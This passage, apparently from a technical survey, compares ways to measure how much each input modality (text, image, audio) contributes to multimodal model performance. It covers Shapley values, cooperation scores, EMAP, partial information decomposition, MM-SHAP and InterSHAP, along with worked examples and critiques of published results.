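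To test this idea, an older model, LMH, was trained on samples from CSS without altering any image or question. Its accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, compared with 57.89% for CSS, so almost all of the improvement came from the mix of answers. An earlier result had pointed to this problem: shuffling the images had very little effect on yes/no questions.

The score also behaved sensibly in a task where a model counts the people in a scene from a photograph and a sound recording. Shuffling the audio cost 3.83 points with sharp photographs and more with blurred ones. (The table of results gives 9.93 points for the blurred photographs, but its accuracies differ by only 5.93.)

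### Is the perceptual score a Shapley value?

Hu and colleagues say that with only two modalities, a modality's perceptual score equals its marginal contribution, by which they mean its Shapley value. The identity above shows that this is true only when C is zero. Otherwise the perceptual score should exceed the Shapley value by half of C.

Their SNLI results confirm this. The table compares their published contributions and perceptual scores, all as percentages of accuracy, with the values the identity predicts.

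| Fusion | Premise: Shapley value | Premise: Shapley value + ½ C | Premise: perceptual score | Hypothesis: Shapley value | Hypothesis: Shapley value + ½ C | Hypothesis: perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 21.3 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| late | 6.4 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| dense | 25.5 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 35.3 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| dynamic dense | 25.6 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 35.2 | 61.2 | 61.1 |

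For the premise under early fusion, the perceptual score is twice the Shapley value, but adding half of C to the Shapley value makes the two nearly equal. Differences of up to 5 points remain because the Shapley values remove a modality by replacing it with zeros, while the perceptual scores shuffle it.

On CMU-MOSEI with early fusion, text has a Shapley value of 11.46 and a perceptual score of 21.76. Nearly all of this difference comes from how the two measures remove text, since C is practically zero. Shuffling the transcripts lowers the network's accuracy to about 63%, well below the majority-class rate of 71%, because the wrong transcripts mislead it.

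#### Shuffling within and between classes

Hu and colleagues' two variants of the perceptual score, which shuffle within a class (in-class) or between classes (out-of-class), separate these effects.

On B-T4SA, replacing a tweet's text with text from a tweet of the same sentiment barely changes the early-fusion network's accuracy (−0.04%), while text from a different class removes 97.34% of it, so the network's predictions follow the text. On SNLI, swapping the premise reduces accuracy by about the same amount within a class and between classes (42.89% and 42.50%), because premises carry no clue to the label and any swap breaks the relation between the sentences. Swapping the hypothesis reduces accuracy by 42.42% within a class and 68.53% between classes, because only the between-class swap also makes the clues in the hypothesis's wording point to the wrong label.

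With two modalities, however, the in-class score does not really measure each one separately. If examples A and B have the same label, giving A the premise of B produces the same pair of sentences as giving B the hypothesis of A. The in-class scores for the premise and the hypothesis must therefore agree when averaged over the test set. The published scores differ by at most half a point for all four SNLI networks. For example, they are 42.9 and 42.4 for early fusion, and 6.9 and 7.1 for late fusion.

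The in-class score is better understood as measuring how much the network depends on the two inputs belonging together, beyond what each reveals about the label. It would be 50 for the XOR task and zero for duplicated modalities, so it distinguishes these two cases, which have identical Shapley values. Unlike C, it cannot turn negative to indicate that either input alone would be enough.

The variants can also be used to check the ordinary score. When the classes are balanced, the ordinary score is a weighted average of the two variants and must lie between them. For the images under late fusion on B-T4SA, the published variants are −0.01 and 0.61 but the ordinary score is 2.09, so at least one of the three is probably wrong.

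### EMAP

Hessel and Lee developed a different test, the empirical multimodally-additive projection, or EMAP. A network is additive if its score for each possible label is a sum of one term that depends only on the text and one that depends only on the image. EMAP replaces a trained network's scores with the closest additive ones and measures how much accuracy this costs. For N test examples, the steps are:

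1. Run the network on all N² combinations of a text and an image, including mismatched ones.
2. For each text, average the label scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average the label scores over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the average over all N² combinations.
5. Pick the label with the highest resulting score, and compare the accuracy with the network's own.

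Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive scores come closer to the network's, measured by squared error over all the combinations. A test set of 500 examples requires 250,000 runs of the network, so for larger sets they recommend repeating the procedure on random samples of about 500 examples.

The first tests used datasets where interactions should matter. Replacing LXMERT with its additive version reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the similar GQA dataset. Both datasets were balanced to prevent models from answering without the picture. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so the additive version still got some useful information from the separate inputs.

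They then tested EMAP on seven tasks built from social media posts, such as predicting a tweet's sentiment or which of two Reddit posts became more popular. On six of them, EMAP changed the best network's result by no more than 0.4 points. On the seventh, a task about how a tweet's text relates to its image, the F1 score fell by 2.4.

Comparing models can mislead researchers, who would often take a higher score as a sign that the better model combines text and image in a more sophisticated way. On one of the sentiment tasks, a nonlinear classifier beat a linear, and therefore additive, one by 80.9% to 76.1%, but nearly all of its advantage came from using each input better separately. It still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed every interaction between text and image.

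These results come from 2020 models, on datasets as small as 600 posts. Hessel and Lee warn that EMAP describes a particular model on a particular dataset, not what the task requires. They suggest that learning interactions may take more data, or stronger processing of each modality, than their models had.

#### Why EMAP and the cooperation score can disagree

EMAP's loss of accuracy is not another estimate of C, as an AND task shows. Each modality carries one binary digit, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is 1 only when both digits are 1. A network can solve this task by computing the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and predicting 1 when it is positive. The score is additive, so EMAP leaves it unchanged and the accuracy stays at 100%.

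With one digit set to 0, the score can no longer be positive, so the network always answers 0 and is right 75% of the time. That is also the majority-class rate, so C = 100 − 75 − 75 + 75 = 25 points.

| Task | Network's score | Accuracy lost under EMAP (points) | C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, digits 0 or 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | 0 | +25 |
| Duplicated modality, digits −1 or +1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | −50 |
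| XOR, digits −1 or +1 | −x₁x₂ | 50 | +50 |

This happens because adding scores does not add accuracies. In the AND task, neither digit can push the score over the threshold alone, but together they can. EMAP detects whether the network's accuracy depends on scores that cannot be written as a sum of separate scores for each input, whereas C detects whether the inputs achieve more together than separately, for whatever reason. Hessel and Lee note that thresholding such a sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary digits, all except XOR and its opposite.

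The late-fusion network on SNLI is a realistic case. Its last layer adds one term from each sentence, so EMAP could not change any of its predictions, but the network's cooperation score is about 7 points. A high C therefore doesn't show that a network computes anything more complicated than a sum. EMAP also can't detect overlap, as the duplicated modality in the table shows.

### Partial information decomposition

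*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2023) uses partial information decomposition to split the information that two modalities give about a label, in bits, into four non-negative parts. Redundancy (R) is available from either modality, unique information (U₁ and U₂) from only one of them, and synergy (S) only from both together.

The split comes from comparing the real data with every possible dataset in which each modality keeps its real relationship to the label but the two modalities may be related to each other in any way. Synergy is the information about the label in the real data minus the smallest amount in any of these datasets. For XOR, this gives one bit of synergy and nothing else. For AND, it gives 0.5 bits of synergy, 0.31 bits of redundancy and no unique information.

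If V(S) is the information that a coalition gives about the label, every two-modality measure so far has a simple expression:

| Measure for modality 1 | In terms of the four parts |
|---|---|
| Solo gain | U₁ + R |
| Leave-one-out drop | U₁ + S |
| Shapley value | U₁ + ½ R + ½ S |
| Cooperation score | S − R |

The last row shows why a cooperation score near zero is ambiguous. In the earlier half-and-half mixture of XOR and duplicated examples, R and S are each 0.5 bits if both inputs show whether an example is XOR or duplicated, so they cancel in the score.

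The second row matches an experiment by Liang and colleagues with a range of trained models. The performance lost when a modality was missing correlated with that modality's unique information at 0.8. Performance also fell sharply when some modalities with hardly any unique information were missing, and among these the loss correlated with synergy at 0.73 but with redundancy at only 0.01. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding criticism that ablation measures dependence on a modality without separating unique from synergistic information.

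The decomposition describes a dataset if Y is the true label, and a model if Y is the model's prediction. For VQA 2.0, Liang and colleagues estimated that synergy makes up 75% of the information about the right answer, which is consistent with the large loss under EMAP. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied the decomposition to the predictions of 26 models without using the correct answers, so its results describe what drives a model's answers, whether or not they are right.

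Measuring unique and synergistic information still involves the problem of removing a modality. To get each model's prediction from the image alone and from the text alone, Xiu and colleagues replace the other input's internal representation with random noise of the same average and spread. If a model then gives a low probability to all the permitted answers, they treat it as guessing evenly among them. Fang and colleagues instead move such predictions gradually towards an even guess, because a sudden switch could be mistaken for unique or synergistic information.

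The estimates can also be far off. Liang and colleagues recovered the exact values for AND and XOR, but on more complex artificial data with about 0.58 bits of pure redundancy, their two estimators gave 0.16 and 0.29 bits. The estimators usually identified the dominant part correctly, so the ranking of the four parts is more reliable than their estimated sizes.

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, turn the decomposition into a contribution score by dividing each modality's unique information by the total unique information. This avoids giving a modality credit for synergy, but goes too far. For XOR and AND the unique information is zero for both inputs, so the score is undefined exactly where both are indispensable. (They describe AND as having some unique information, but the exact value is zero.)

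### Splitting cooperation equally

The Shapley value gives each modality half of C, which a critic can fairly call a convention. In the SNLI example, neither sentence produces the 35 points of cooperation alone, and no measurement could show how many of them are due to the premise. Verdinelli and Wasserman similarly question the efficiency axiom, because there is no obvious reason why importance should add up to a total when features interact.

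The symmetry axiom forces the equal split, however different a photograph and a short caption may be. An analyst who rejects this needs another rule, and the alternatives have problems too. For example, dividing C in proportion to the solo gains would give the SNLI premise 0.15 of the 35 points, for a total score of 0.2, although the network loses 35 points without the premise. For XOR, the rule is undefined because both solo gains are zero.

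A better reply is that nobody has to split C. The full 49.1 points for early fusion can be written as 0.1 from the premise alone, 14.0 from the hypothesis alone and 35.1 more from having both. Hasić and colleagues report their scores this way. For two modalities this is clearer than a pair of Shapley values, and readers who want those can add half of C to each modality's solo gain.

The number of separate terms grows with the number of modalities. Four modalities have 4 solo gains, 6 pair terms, 4 triple terms and one term for all four, 15 in total. Some form of averaging is then useful, and the equal split is a reasonable default as long as the coalition accuracies are published with it.

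### When a simple ablation is enough

If a claim is about losing one particular input, the leave-one-out drop is the right measure, and a Shapley value would understate or overstate the damage.

Simple ablation is also enough when one modality alone matches the full network and the other alone does no better than guessing. C is then close to zero, and the solo gain, the drop and the Shapley value are nearly equal. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) reports such a case for a robotics dataset with vision and touch. In the decomposition, vision had substantial unique information and touch had almost none. The ablation results were consistent with this. Predictions from vision alone had a correlation of 0.98 with the true values, the same as predictions from both inputs, while those from touch alone had a correlation of 0.05.

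When removing a modality barely lowers accuracy, the network must also be tested on that modality alone to tell whether it ignores the modality. If accuracy is then no better than baseline, the network probably makes little use of the modality for this task. If accuracy is high, the network can use the modality but also gets the same information from elsewhere in the input.

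## Scoring the model's outputs instead of its accuracy

An accuracy-based score measures how much an input improves the network's accuracy, while an output-based score measures how much it changes the network's output, such as the probability of an answer, whether or not that answer is right. The coalitions and the Shapley formulas stay the same, and only the value function V(S) changes. In practice the results can differ a great deal, partly because most output-based methods also take absolute values.

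### What accuracy leaves out

Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which a hospital may not have for its newest patients. Accuracy also changes only when the network's top answer changes. With two possible answers, a picture that raises the probability of the right one from 0.55 to 0.95 has no effect on accuracy, while a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. This matters most for single predictions and small test sets, because a large test set will include some examples close enough to the threshold for a weak influence to change the answer.

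Accuracy-based scores also miss inputs that a model uses to reach a wrong answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that a model may rely on an image but misread it. The model is then wrong both with and without the image, so the score counts the image as unused.

They also argue that accuracy fails on image-sentence alignment, the task of judging whether a caption fits a picture. If a photograph of a dog is paired with a caption about a cat, a network that compares the two will correctly output "no match". But it will probably give the same output when the image is blank, so the image gets no credit. Accuracy is still useful for this task when the test set also contains matching pairs. If half the pairs match and the network outputs "no match" whenever an input is missing, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% without the image, and its cooperation score is +50 points, the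 same as for XOR.

### Influence that helps nobody

Output-based scores have the opposite weakness, because they include influence that doesn't improve accuracy. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) computed these scores for six models answering multiple-choice questions about videos. They used the logit of the correct answer, which is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability. On 50 five-option questions from the EgoSchema dataset, FrozenBiLM, an early model, was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Masking the video left its accuracy unchanged, and masking the question or the answer options changed it by 2 points, equivalent to one of the 50 questions. The output-based scores still attributed 9% of the influence to the video, 33% to the question and 58% to the options.

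Those percentages give each modality's share of the change in the model's output, but none of that change helped the model answer correctly. They also always sum to 100%, so they would look the same if the output had barely changed. A paper that reports shares should therefore also report the total change in the output.

A developer diagnosing a model's failures needs to know when an input affects the output without improving predictions, but these shares can't show whether it improves them.

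### MM-SHAP

MM-SHAP measures how a vision-language model's reliance divides between text and image. The players are small pieces of the input: text tokens (words or parts of words) and image patches. For one image and caption, the steps are:

1. Cut the image into about as many patches as the caption has tokens, which usually means 16 patches.
2. Run the model on randomly chosen coalitions of tokens and patches. A mask token replaces each absent text token, and zeros replace each absent patch. With p pieces in total, the method uses 2p + 1 coalitions, or about 81 for a typical caption.
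3. Estimate the Shapley value φ of each piece from the changes in the model's output.
4. Add up the absolute values for each modality and convert the sums into shares:

text share = Σ |φ(text tokens)| / ( Σ |φ(text tokens)| + Σ |φ(image patches)| )

The image share is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values to measure whether a piece is active, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the output. Processing one image-caption pair took 2 to 15 seconds on a single graphics card, depending on the model.

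They say that sampling so few coalitions hardly affects averages over a dataset, because the errors cancel out. That argument works for signed Shapley values but is weaker for absolute ones. If a token's true value is zero, estimates of +0.02 and −0.02 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.02. Sampling noise therefore increases both the text and image sums, and with equal numbers of tokens and patches it tends to pull the text share towards 50%.

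#### Six models and four tasks

The experiments covered visual question answering on two datasets (VQA and GQA), image-sentence alignment, and VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each correct caption with a version altered in one detail, such as a number or an action. The six models were LXMERT, CLIP (which encodes the image and text separately and then compares them) and four versions of ALBEF. Two of the ALBEF versions were fine-tuned for image retrieval on different datasets, a third for locating objects in pictures, and the fourth for question answering. Accuracy in the table is how often a model rated the correct caption above the altered one, so guessing would give 50%. The last two columns use MSCOCO photographs, paired first with their own captions and then with random ones.

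| Model | VALSE accuracy (%) | Text share, VALSE (%) | Text share, own caption (%) | Text share, random caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.0 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| LXMERT | 59.6 | 41.9 | 35.5 | 62.8 |
| ALBEF, retrieval (MSCOCO) | 73.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 54.3 |
| ALBEF, retrieval (Flickr30k) | 72.1 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 56.6 |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 66.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| ALBEF, question answering | 50.7 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 62.8 |

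Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that models differ in which modality they favour, contrary to earlier claims that they all favour the same one. They describe CLIP as balanced, LXMERT as more visual and ALBEF as more textual. These results are not fully comparable, because the value function is a probability for LXMERT and ALBEF but a raw similarity score for CLIP.

LXMERT's label also depends on the data. Its text share rises from 35.5% with matching captions to 62.8% with random ones. The researchers cite its 41.9% text share on VALSE as evidence against Gat and colleagues' finding that it relies more on text. But Gat and colleagues tested it on visual question answering, where MM-SHAP also gives text the larger share, 51.5% on VQA and 57.8% on GQA. The two methods nearly agree on VQA, where the text drop makes up 56% of the combined text and image drops in the perceptual scores.

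The ALBEF version fine-tuned for question answering rejected every VALSE caption, correct or altered, but it still has a text share of 62.4%. The researchers count this as an advantage, because accuracy is uninformative for such a model. It is also a reason for caution, because the input pieces that get credit changed a probability that never crossed the threshold for accepting a caption.

A counting test shows how accuracy and text share can complement each other. When the correct captions contained small numbers, which are common in training data, LXMERT chose correctly 69.2% of the time. When the altered captions contained the small numbers instead, its accuracy fell to 42.6%. Its text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. The model seems to have used its inputs in much the same way both times, but the accuracy scores show that this worked only when the small numbers were correct.

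### How the input is cut up

A sum of absolute values depends on how many pieces carry the information. If a model can answer a question only when it receives all nine words and one particular image patch, each of these ten pieces gets a tenth of the credit by symmetry. The text share is then 90%, even though the model cannot answer without the image. If the players were whole modalities, text and image would get 50% each.

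Matching the number of patches to the number of words doesn't solve this, because the other patches add nothing. Pollard and Wray tried averaging the absolute values in each modality instead of adding them, since one of their models received 180 video frames and many small values can add up to a large sum. This model, VideoLLaMA3, gave these results on EgoSchema:

| Measure | Video | Question | Answer options |
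|---|---|---|---|
| Share of summed values (%) | 30 | 14 | 56 |
| Share of average value per piece (%) | 14 | 40 | 46 |
| Accuracy lost when masked (points) | 26 | 6 | 48 |

The summed values rank the modalities in the same order as the accuracy losses, while the averages place the question well above the video. The averages only compare how much a typical frame and a typical word matter, and the video's average would fall if someone added blank frames. Treating each modality as a single player is a simpler way to compare them and makes sampling unnecessary.

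### Models that generate text

A model that generates its answer produces a probability for each output token, so each piece of input has one Shapley value per output token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to such models. For each output token, they divide the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values. They then average these ratios over the output tokens for each piece of input and add up the absolute values of the averages within each modality.

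They tested four open models with 7 billion parameters each on 100 examples per dataset. The table gives text shares on VQA when the models answered, explained their answer afterwards, or reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Answer (%) | Explanation afterwards (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 |
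| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

When answering, the models relied far more on text than the older encoders had. The image mattered more in explanations than in answers, though only by two points for mPLUG-Owl3. The paper says that reliance on text increased on a version of GQA balanced to remove verbal clues, but its results table shows the text share unchanged for one model and 1 to 4 points lower for the others.

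The nine-word example is a reason to interpret the text share cautiously. A question usually makes little sense with several words missing, while most patches of a photograph can be removed without changing the answer. A model can therefore have a text share of 90% and still need the picture. The change in text share between answering and explaining is better evidence, because the image stays the same and the method keeps the numbers of patches and text tokens similar.

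The researchers also compared how credit was spread over the input when a model answered and when it explained its answer, on a scale from −1 (opposite patterns) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). On VQA, mPLUG-Owl3 averaged 0.43 and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral averaged −0.07. The calculation took about 7 minutes per example, or 25 for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

Two papers can also report different MM-SHAP scores for identical data if they take absolute values at different stages. Suppose a model writes two tokens. An image patch has a ratio of +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, and a word has +0.5 for both. Averaging over the tokens before taking absolute values gives the patch 0 and the word 0.5, so the text share is 100%. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* takes absolute values for each output token before adding them up, which would give a text share of 50%.

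The music study also shows that absolute values hide whether a modality raised or lowered the score of an answer. It tested two models on four-option questions about recordings. Qwen-Audio had an accuracy of 44% and an audio share of 23%. MU-LLaMA had an accuracy of 30%, close to guessing, but an audio share of 50%, apparently a perfect balance. Its negative contributions were as strong as its positive ones, so much of that 50% came from sounds that lowered the score of the answer it gave. Qwen-Audio's contributions from sound were smaller but more closely matched the relevant parts of the recording. When it named a bell, the positive values were concentrated around the moment the bell rang.

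### InterSHAP

InterSHAP measures what fraction of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between modalities (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*). It treats each modality as one player and uses class probabilities as the value function, so it needs no labels.

For each example, the method computes the Shapley interaction index I(i,j) of every pair of modalities. It also computes the main effect m(i) of each modality, which is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its interactions with the others.

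The global version then averages each of these over all examples and takes absolute values of the averages. Writing the averages with a bar:

InterSHAP = Σ |Ī(i,j)| / ( Σ |m̄(i)| + Σ |Ī(i,j)| )

The sums over I count each pair once. The paper calls the denominator the model's behaviour, and dividing |m̄(i)| by it gives the share due to modality i alone. With two modalities, I(1,2) is the cooperation score C and the main effects are the solo gains.

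The per-sample version computes the same ratio for a single example, using the absolute values of that example's effects. An analyst can also average these ratios over a dataset. Wenderoth and colleagues recommend the global version for describing a model and the per-sample version for explaining individual predictions.

#### Synergy and redundancy look alike

Taking absolute values removes the sign of the interaction, which distinguishes inputs that complement each other from inputs that overlap. The table gives the average probability of the predicted class for two invented networks.

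| Network | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | C | InterSHAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inputs complement each other | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 20 |
| inputs overlap | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 20 |

The overlapping network's score of 20% cross-modal interaction is not a sign of successful fusion. Two exact copies of a useful input score higher, at 33%, because the solo gains are 0.5 each and C is −0.5. XOR scores 100%.

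The global and per-sample versions also treat cancellation differently. In the earlier test set of half XOR examples and half duplicated ones, C is +0.5 on one half and −0.5 on the other, so the average is zero and the global InterSHAP is 0%. The per-sample scores are 100% and 33%, which average to 67%. Wenderoth and colleagues chose the global version partly because it lets opposing effects cancel, which keeps the score from being inflated. But in this test set, the cancellation hides interaction that occurs in every example. Publishing the signed interactions, with their spread across examples, avoids both problems.

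The analyst also has to use the probability of each example's own predicted or correct class. If the analyst always uses the probability of label 1, XOR gives an interaction of +0.5 on examples with that label and −0.5 on the rest, and these average to zero over a balanced test set.

#### A case for ignoring accuracy

Wenderoth and colleagues accept that the value of a score unrelated to performance is debatable, but defend InterSHAP as a debugging tool. Their example is a network that identifies four types of blood-forming cell from RNA and protein measurements. With early fusion, its InterSHAP is only 1.9%, and EMAP detects no loss of performance when interactions are removed. But for cells that the network identifies as B-cell progenitors, the average probability it assigns to that class rises from 0.007 without inputs to 0.53 with both inputs, and interaction accounts for 0.45 of the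 rise. These are 97 of the dataset's 7,132 cells, too few to affect overall accuracy much.

According to the paper, predictions for the smaller classes depend largely on interaction. That is true of B-cell progenitors, but for monocyte progenitors, the other small class, interaction contributes 0.12, compared with 0.60 for RNA and 0.22 for protein. An analyst with labels could also look for the B-cell effect by computing accuracy separately for each class. But the test set has only about 15 B-cell progenitors, so each one would change the class's accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points, and probabilities give a finer measurement.

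### Interactions between words and image patches

InterSHAP can't show which part of an image interacts with which word. *MultiSHAP* estimates a matrix of these interactions, with one row per image patch and one column per text token. The value function is an answer's logit for question answering and the similarity of the image and text representations for retrieval.

The method draws random coalitions and computes the interaction for each pair of a patch and a token that are both absent from the coalition. It then averages the results for each pair. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip, one example with 49 patches took 17.5 seconds with 32 coalitions, 37.2 seconds with 64 and 70 seconds with 128. With 128 coalitions, 500 examples took nearly ten hours.

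The published algorithm draws every coalition with equal probability, so its average estimates the Banzhaf interaction index rather than the Shapley interaction index. The Shapley index gives each coalition size the same total weight, but with 49 patches and 10 words, nearly all coalitions drawn with equal probability leave between a third and two thirds of the pieces in place. The paper also mentions stratifying the sample by coalition size, which could correct this if every size got equal weight.

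*MultiSHAP* summarises a matrix with the synergy ratio, the sum of the positive cells divided by the sum of all absolute values. A ratio above 0.5 means positive interactions outweigh negative ones. The ratio uses the signs of the interactions, which InterSHAP discards, although a negative cell can mean either overlap or conflicting evidence.

The main finding is that positive and negative interactions can each help or hurt. A model for diagnosing rare genetic syndromes from facial photographs correctly recognised Cornelia de Lange syndrome in one patient, with positive interactions around the eyes and the groove above the lip. It misdiagnosed another patient with the same syndrome, with negative interactions around the eyes and mouth. A general question-answering model correctly answered that two dogs were not both white, although negative interactions dominated (ratio 0.41). It gave the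 wrong colour for a bottle top, with a ratio of 0.62, because the question interacted with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge.

These are interpretations of a few selected heatmaps, and the paper doesn't test whether the ratio predicts errors across a dataset. It also calls the scored class both the predicted answer and the correct answer. This matters when the model is wrong, because a patch can then support the model's answer and count against the correct one.

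The dataset averages are less informative. They range from 0.515 to 0.558 across four datasets, and random noise around zero would give 0.5. The pattern is clearer in three groups of patients, where the score is higher for syndromes with more distinctive facial features: 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, 0.59 for Noonan syndrome and 0.54 for Angelman syndrome. Three groups are too few to establish a relationship.

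Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, deliberately use Banzhaf weights. Their method, FIxLIP, keeps each patch or token with a chosen probability p. When p is 0.7, most test inputs still resemble real ones, so fewer pictures are masked too heavily for the model to recognise. With models such as CLIP that encode the two modalities separately, the analyst can also save time by encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts, then comparing all million combinations. This made the model's part of the computation more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster.

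To test whether such a matrix is worth the effort, they also joined pictures of several objects into one image, named the objects in the text, and measured how much of the explanation correctly linked each word to its object. With four objects, ordinary Shapley values scored 0.37, where random scores would get 0.25, while Shapley interactions scored 0.86 and FIxLIP with p = 0.7 scored 0.85. Ordinary Shapley values give each word and patch a separate score, which can show that both matter but not which word belongs with which patch. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a medical version of this kind of model.

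### The scale changes the interaction

In a two-class network, the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, 2 means 0.881 and 4 means 0.982. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0 with no inputs, and each of two inputs adds 2. The inputs don't interact on the logit scale, because 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. On the probability scale, the same network has an interaction of

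0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28.

The inputs seem to overlap because the probability is already close to its limit of 1 when the second one arrives. If the logit starts at −3 instead, the same two inputs seem to cooperate:

| Scale | Starting logit | Neither | One input | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
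| Log probability | 0 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy (%) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | −50 |
| Logit | −3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.24 |
| Log probability | −3 | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Accuracy (%) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |

These numbers are all correct. The inputs' contributions add exactly in log-odds, but how much an input changes the probability depends on the probability before that input is added. A claim that two modalities interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale on which the output is measured.

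A late-fusion network that adds one term from each modality to its logits always has zero interaction on the logit scale, but usually has some on the probability scale. In the blood-cell study, late fusion gave an InterSHAP of 0.4%. If only a linear output layer followed the fusion, all of that interaction came from converting logits into probabilities.

Scoring by log probability also biases interactions downwards. With two classes, if two inputs both support the correct answer and their effects add on the logit scale, their interaction in log probability is always negative. A positive interaction between two inputs that support the correct answer is therefore good evidence that their effects do more than add. However, some of the measured overlap comes only from the log probability curve flattening as the probability approaches 1.

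Raw logits are a problem when there are more than two classes. If an input adds 2 to every class's logit, the probabilities stay the same, but a score based on one class's logit credits the input with 2 units. Scoring the difference between the chosen class's logit and that of its main competing class, with the same competing class for all coalitions, avoids this.

### Choosing a value function

An analyst has to choose a scale for the output and which answer's score to track. Tracking the correct answer shows which inputs support it, but requires labels. Tracking the answer the network gives to the intact input shows which inputs led to that answer, without needing labels. The two answers are the same when the network is right.

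| Value function | Suitable question | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How much does each modality improve the network's decisions? | needs labels and a stated guessing rate |
| Log probability of the correct answer | How much evidence for the truth does each modality supply? | a few confident errors can dominate the mean, so report the median too |
| Difference between logits | Does the network do more than add up evidence from each modality? | large changes may not affect any decision |
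| Probability of the given answer | What moved the number that a user sees? | effects shrink near 0 and 1 |

Output-based scores also need a value for V(∅), and the majority-class rate can't serve as that value. Analysts usually either use the network's output when everything is masked, even though that output depends on chance details of training, or assume that all answers are equally probable, as *Lluna* does.

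All four value functions can be computed from the same runs, since each run produces a logit for every class. After running every coalition, an analyst can check whether an interaction keeps its sign from one scale to another without running the model again. If accuracy shows cooperation and the logit difference shows none, the inputs add up to enough evidence to change the answer.

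## Checking the scores on models whose behaviour is known

On a real dataset, nobody knows how much of a network's performance comes from combining its inputs, so a score can't be checked against the correct value. Wenderoth and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their study of blood cells. They could only compare InterSHAP with other measures. Partial information decomposition (PID) scores fell from early to late fusion, as InterSHAP scores did, while EMAP scores showed no interaction in any of the networks. Two measures can agree because they share an error, and when they disagree, the data don't show which is wrong.

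Researchers who generate their own data know which modality determines the label, but a network trained on that data may still fail to learn the task as designed. The cleanest test therefore applies the score to a fixed formula instead of a network, so that any error comes from the score.

### The XOR experiments

Wenderoth and colleagues tested both formulas and networks. Each of their synthetic datasets has 20,000 examples and two to four modalities, and each modality is a list of about 100 numbers. An XOR rule generates the labels, and the datasets differ in where the information sits:

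- Uniqueness: one modality holds all of it.
- Synergy: it is spread over the modalities and is useful only in combination.
- Redundancy: every modality carries the same information.
- Random: there is nothing to learn.

They scored the XOR formula on the uniqueness and synergy data, and small three-layer networks on all four types. The networks used early fusion, which had produced the most interaction in a comparison of three fusion types. With two modalities, the results were:

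| Score | Uniqueness, formula | Uniqueness, network | Synergy, formula | Synergy, network | Redundancy, network | Random, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP, global (%) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 38.6 | 57.8 |
| InterSHAP, per sample (%) | 1.8 | 3.4 | 96.9 | 85.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| PID synergy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| EMAP loss (F1 points) | 0 | 0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
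| SHAPE cooperation (F1 points) | 1.6 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |

Global InterSHAP is within 0.3 points of the correct score in both tests on the formula. The per-sample version is off by 1.8 and 3.1 points, probably because masking errors cancel out over a dataset but not within one example.

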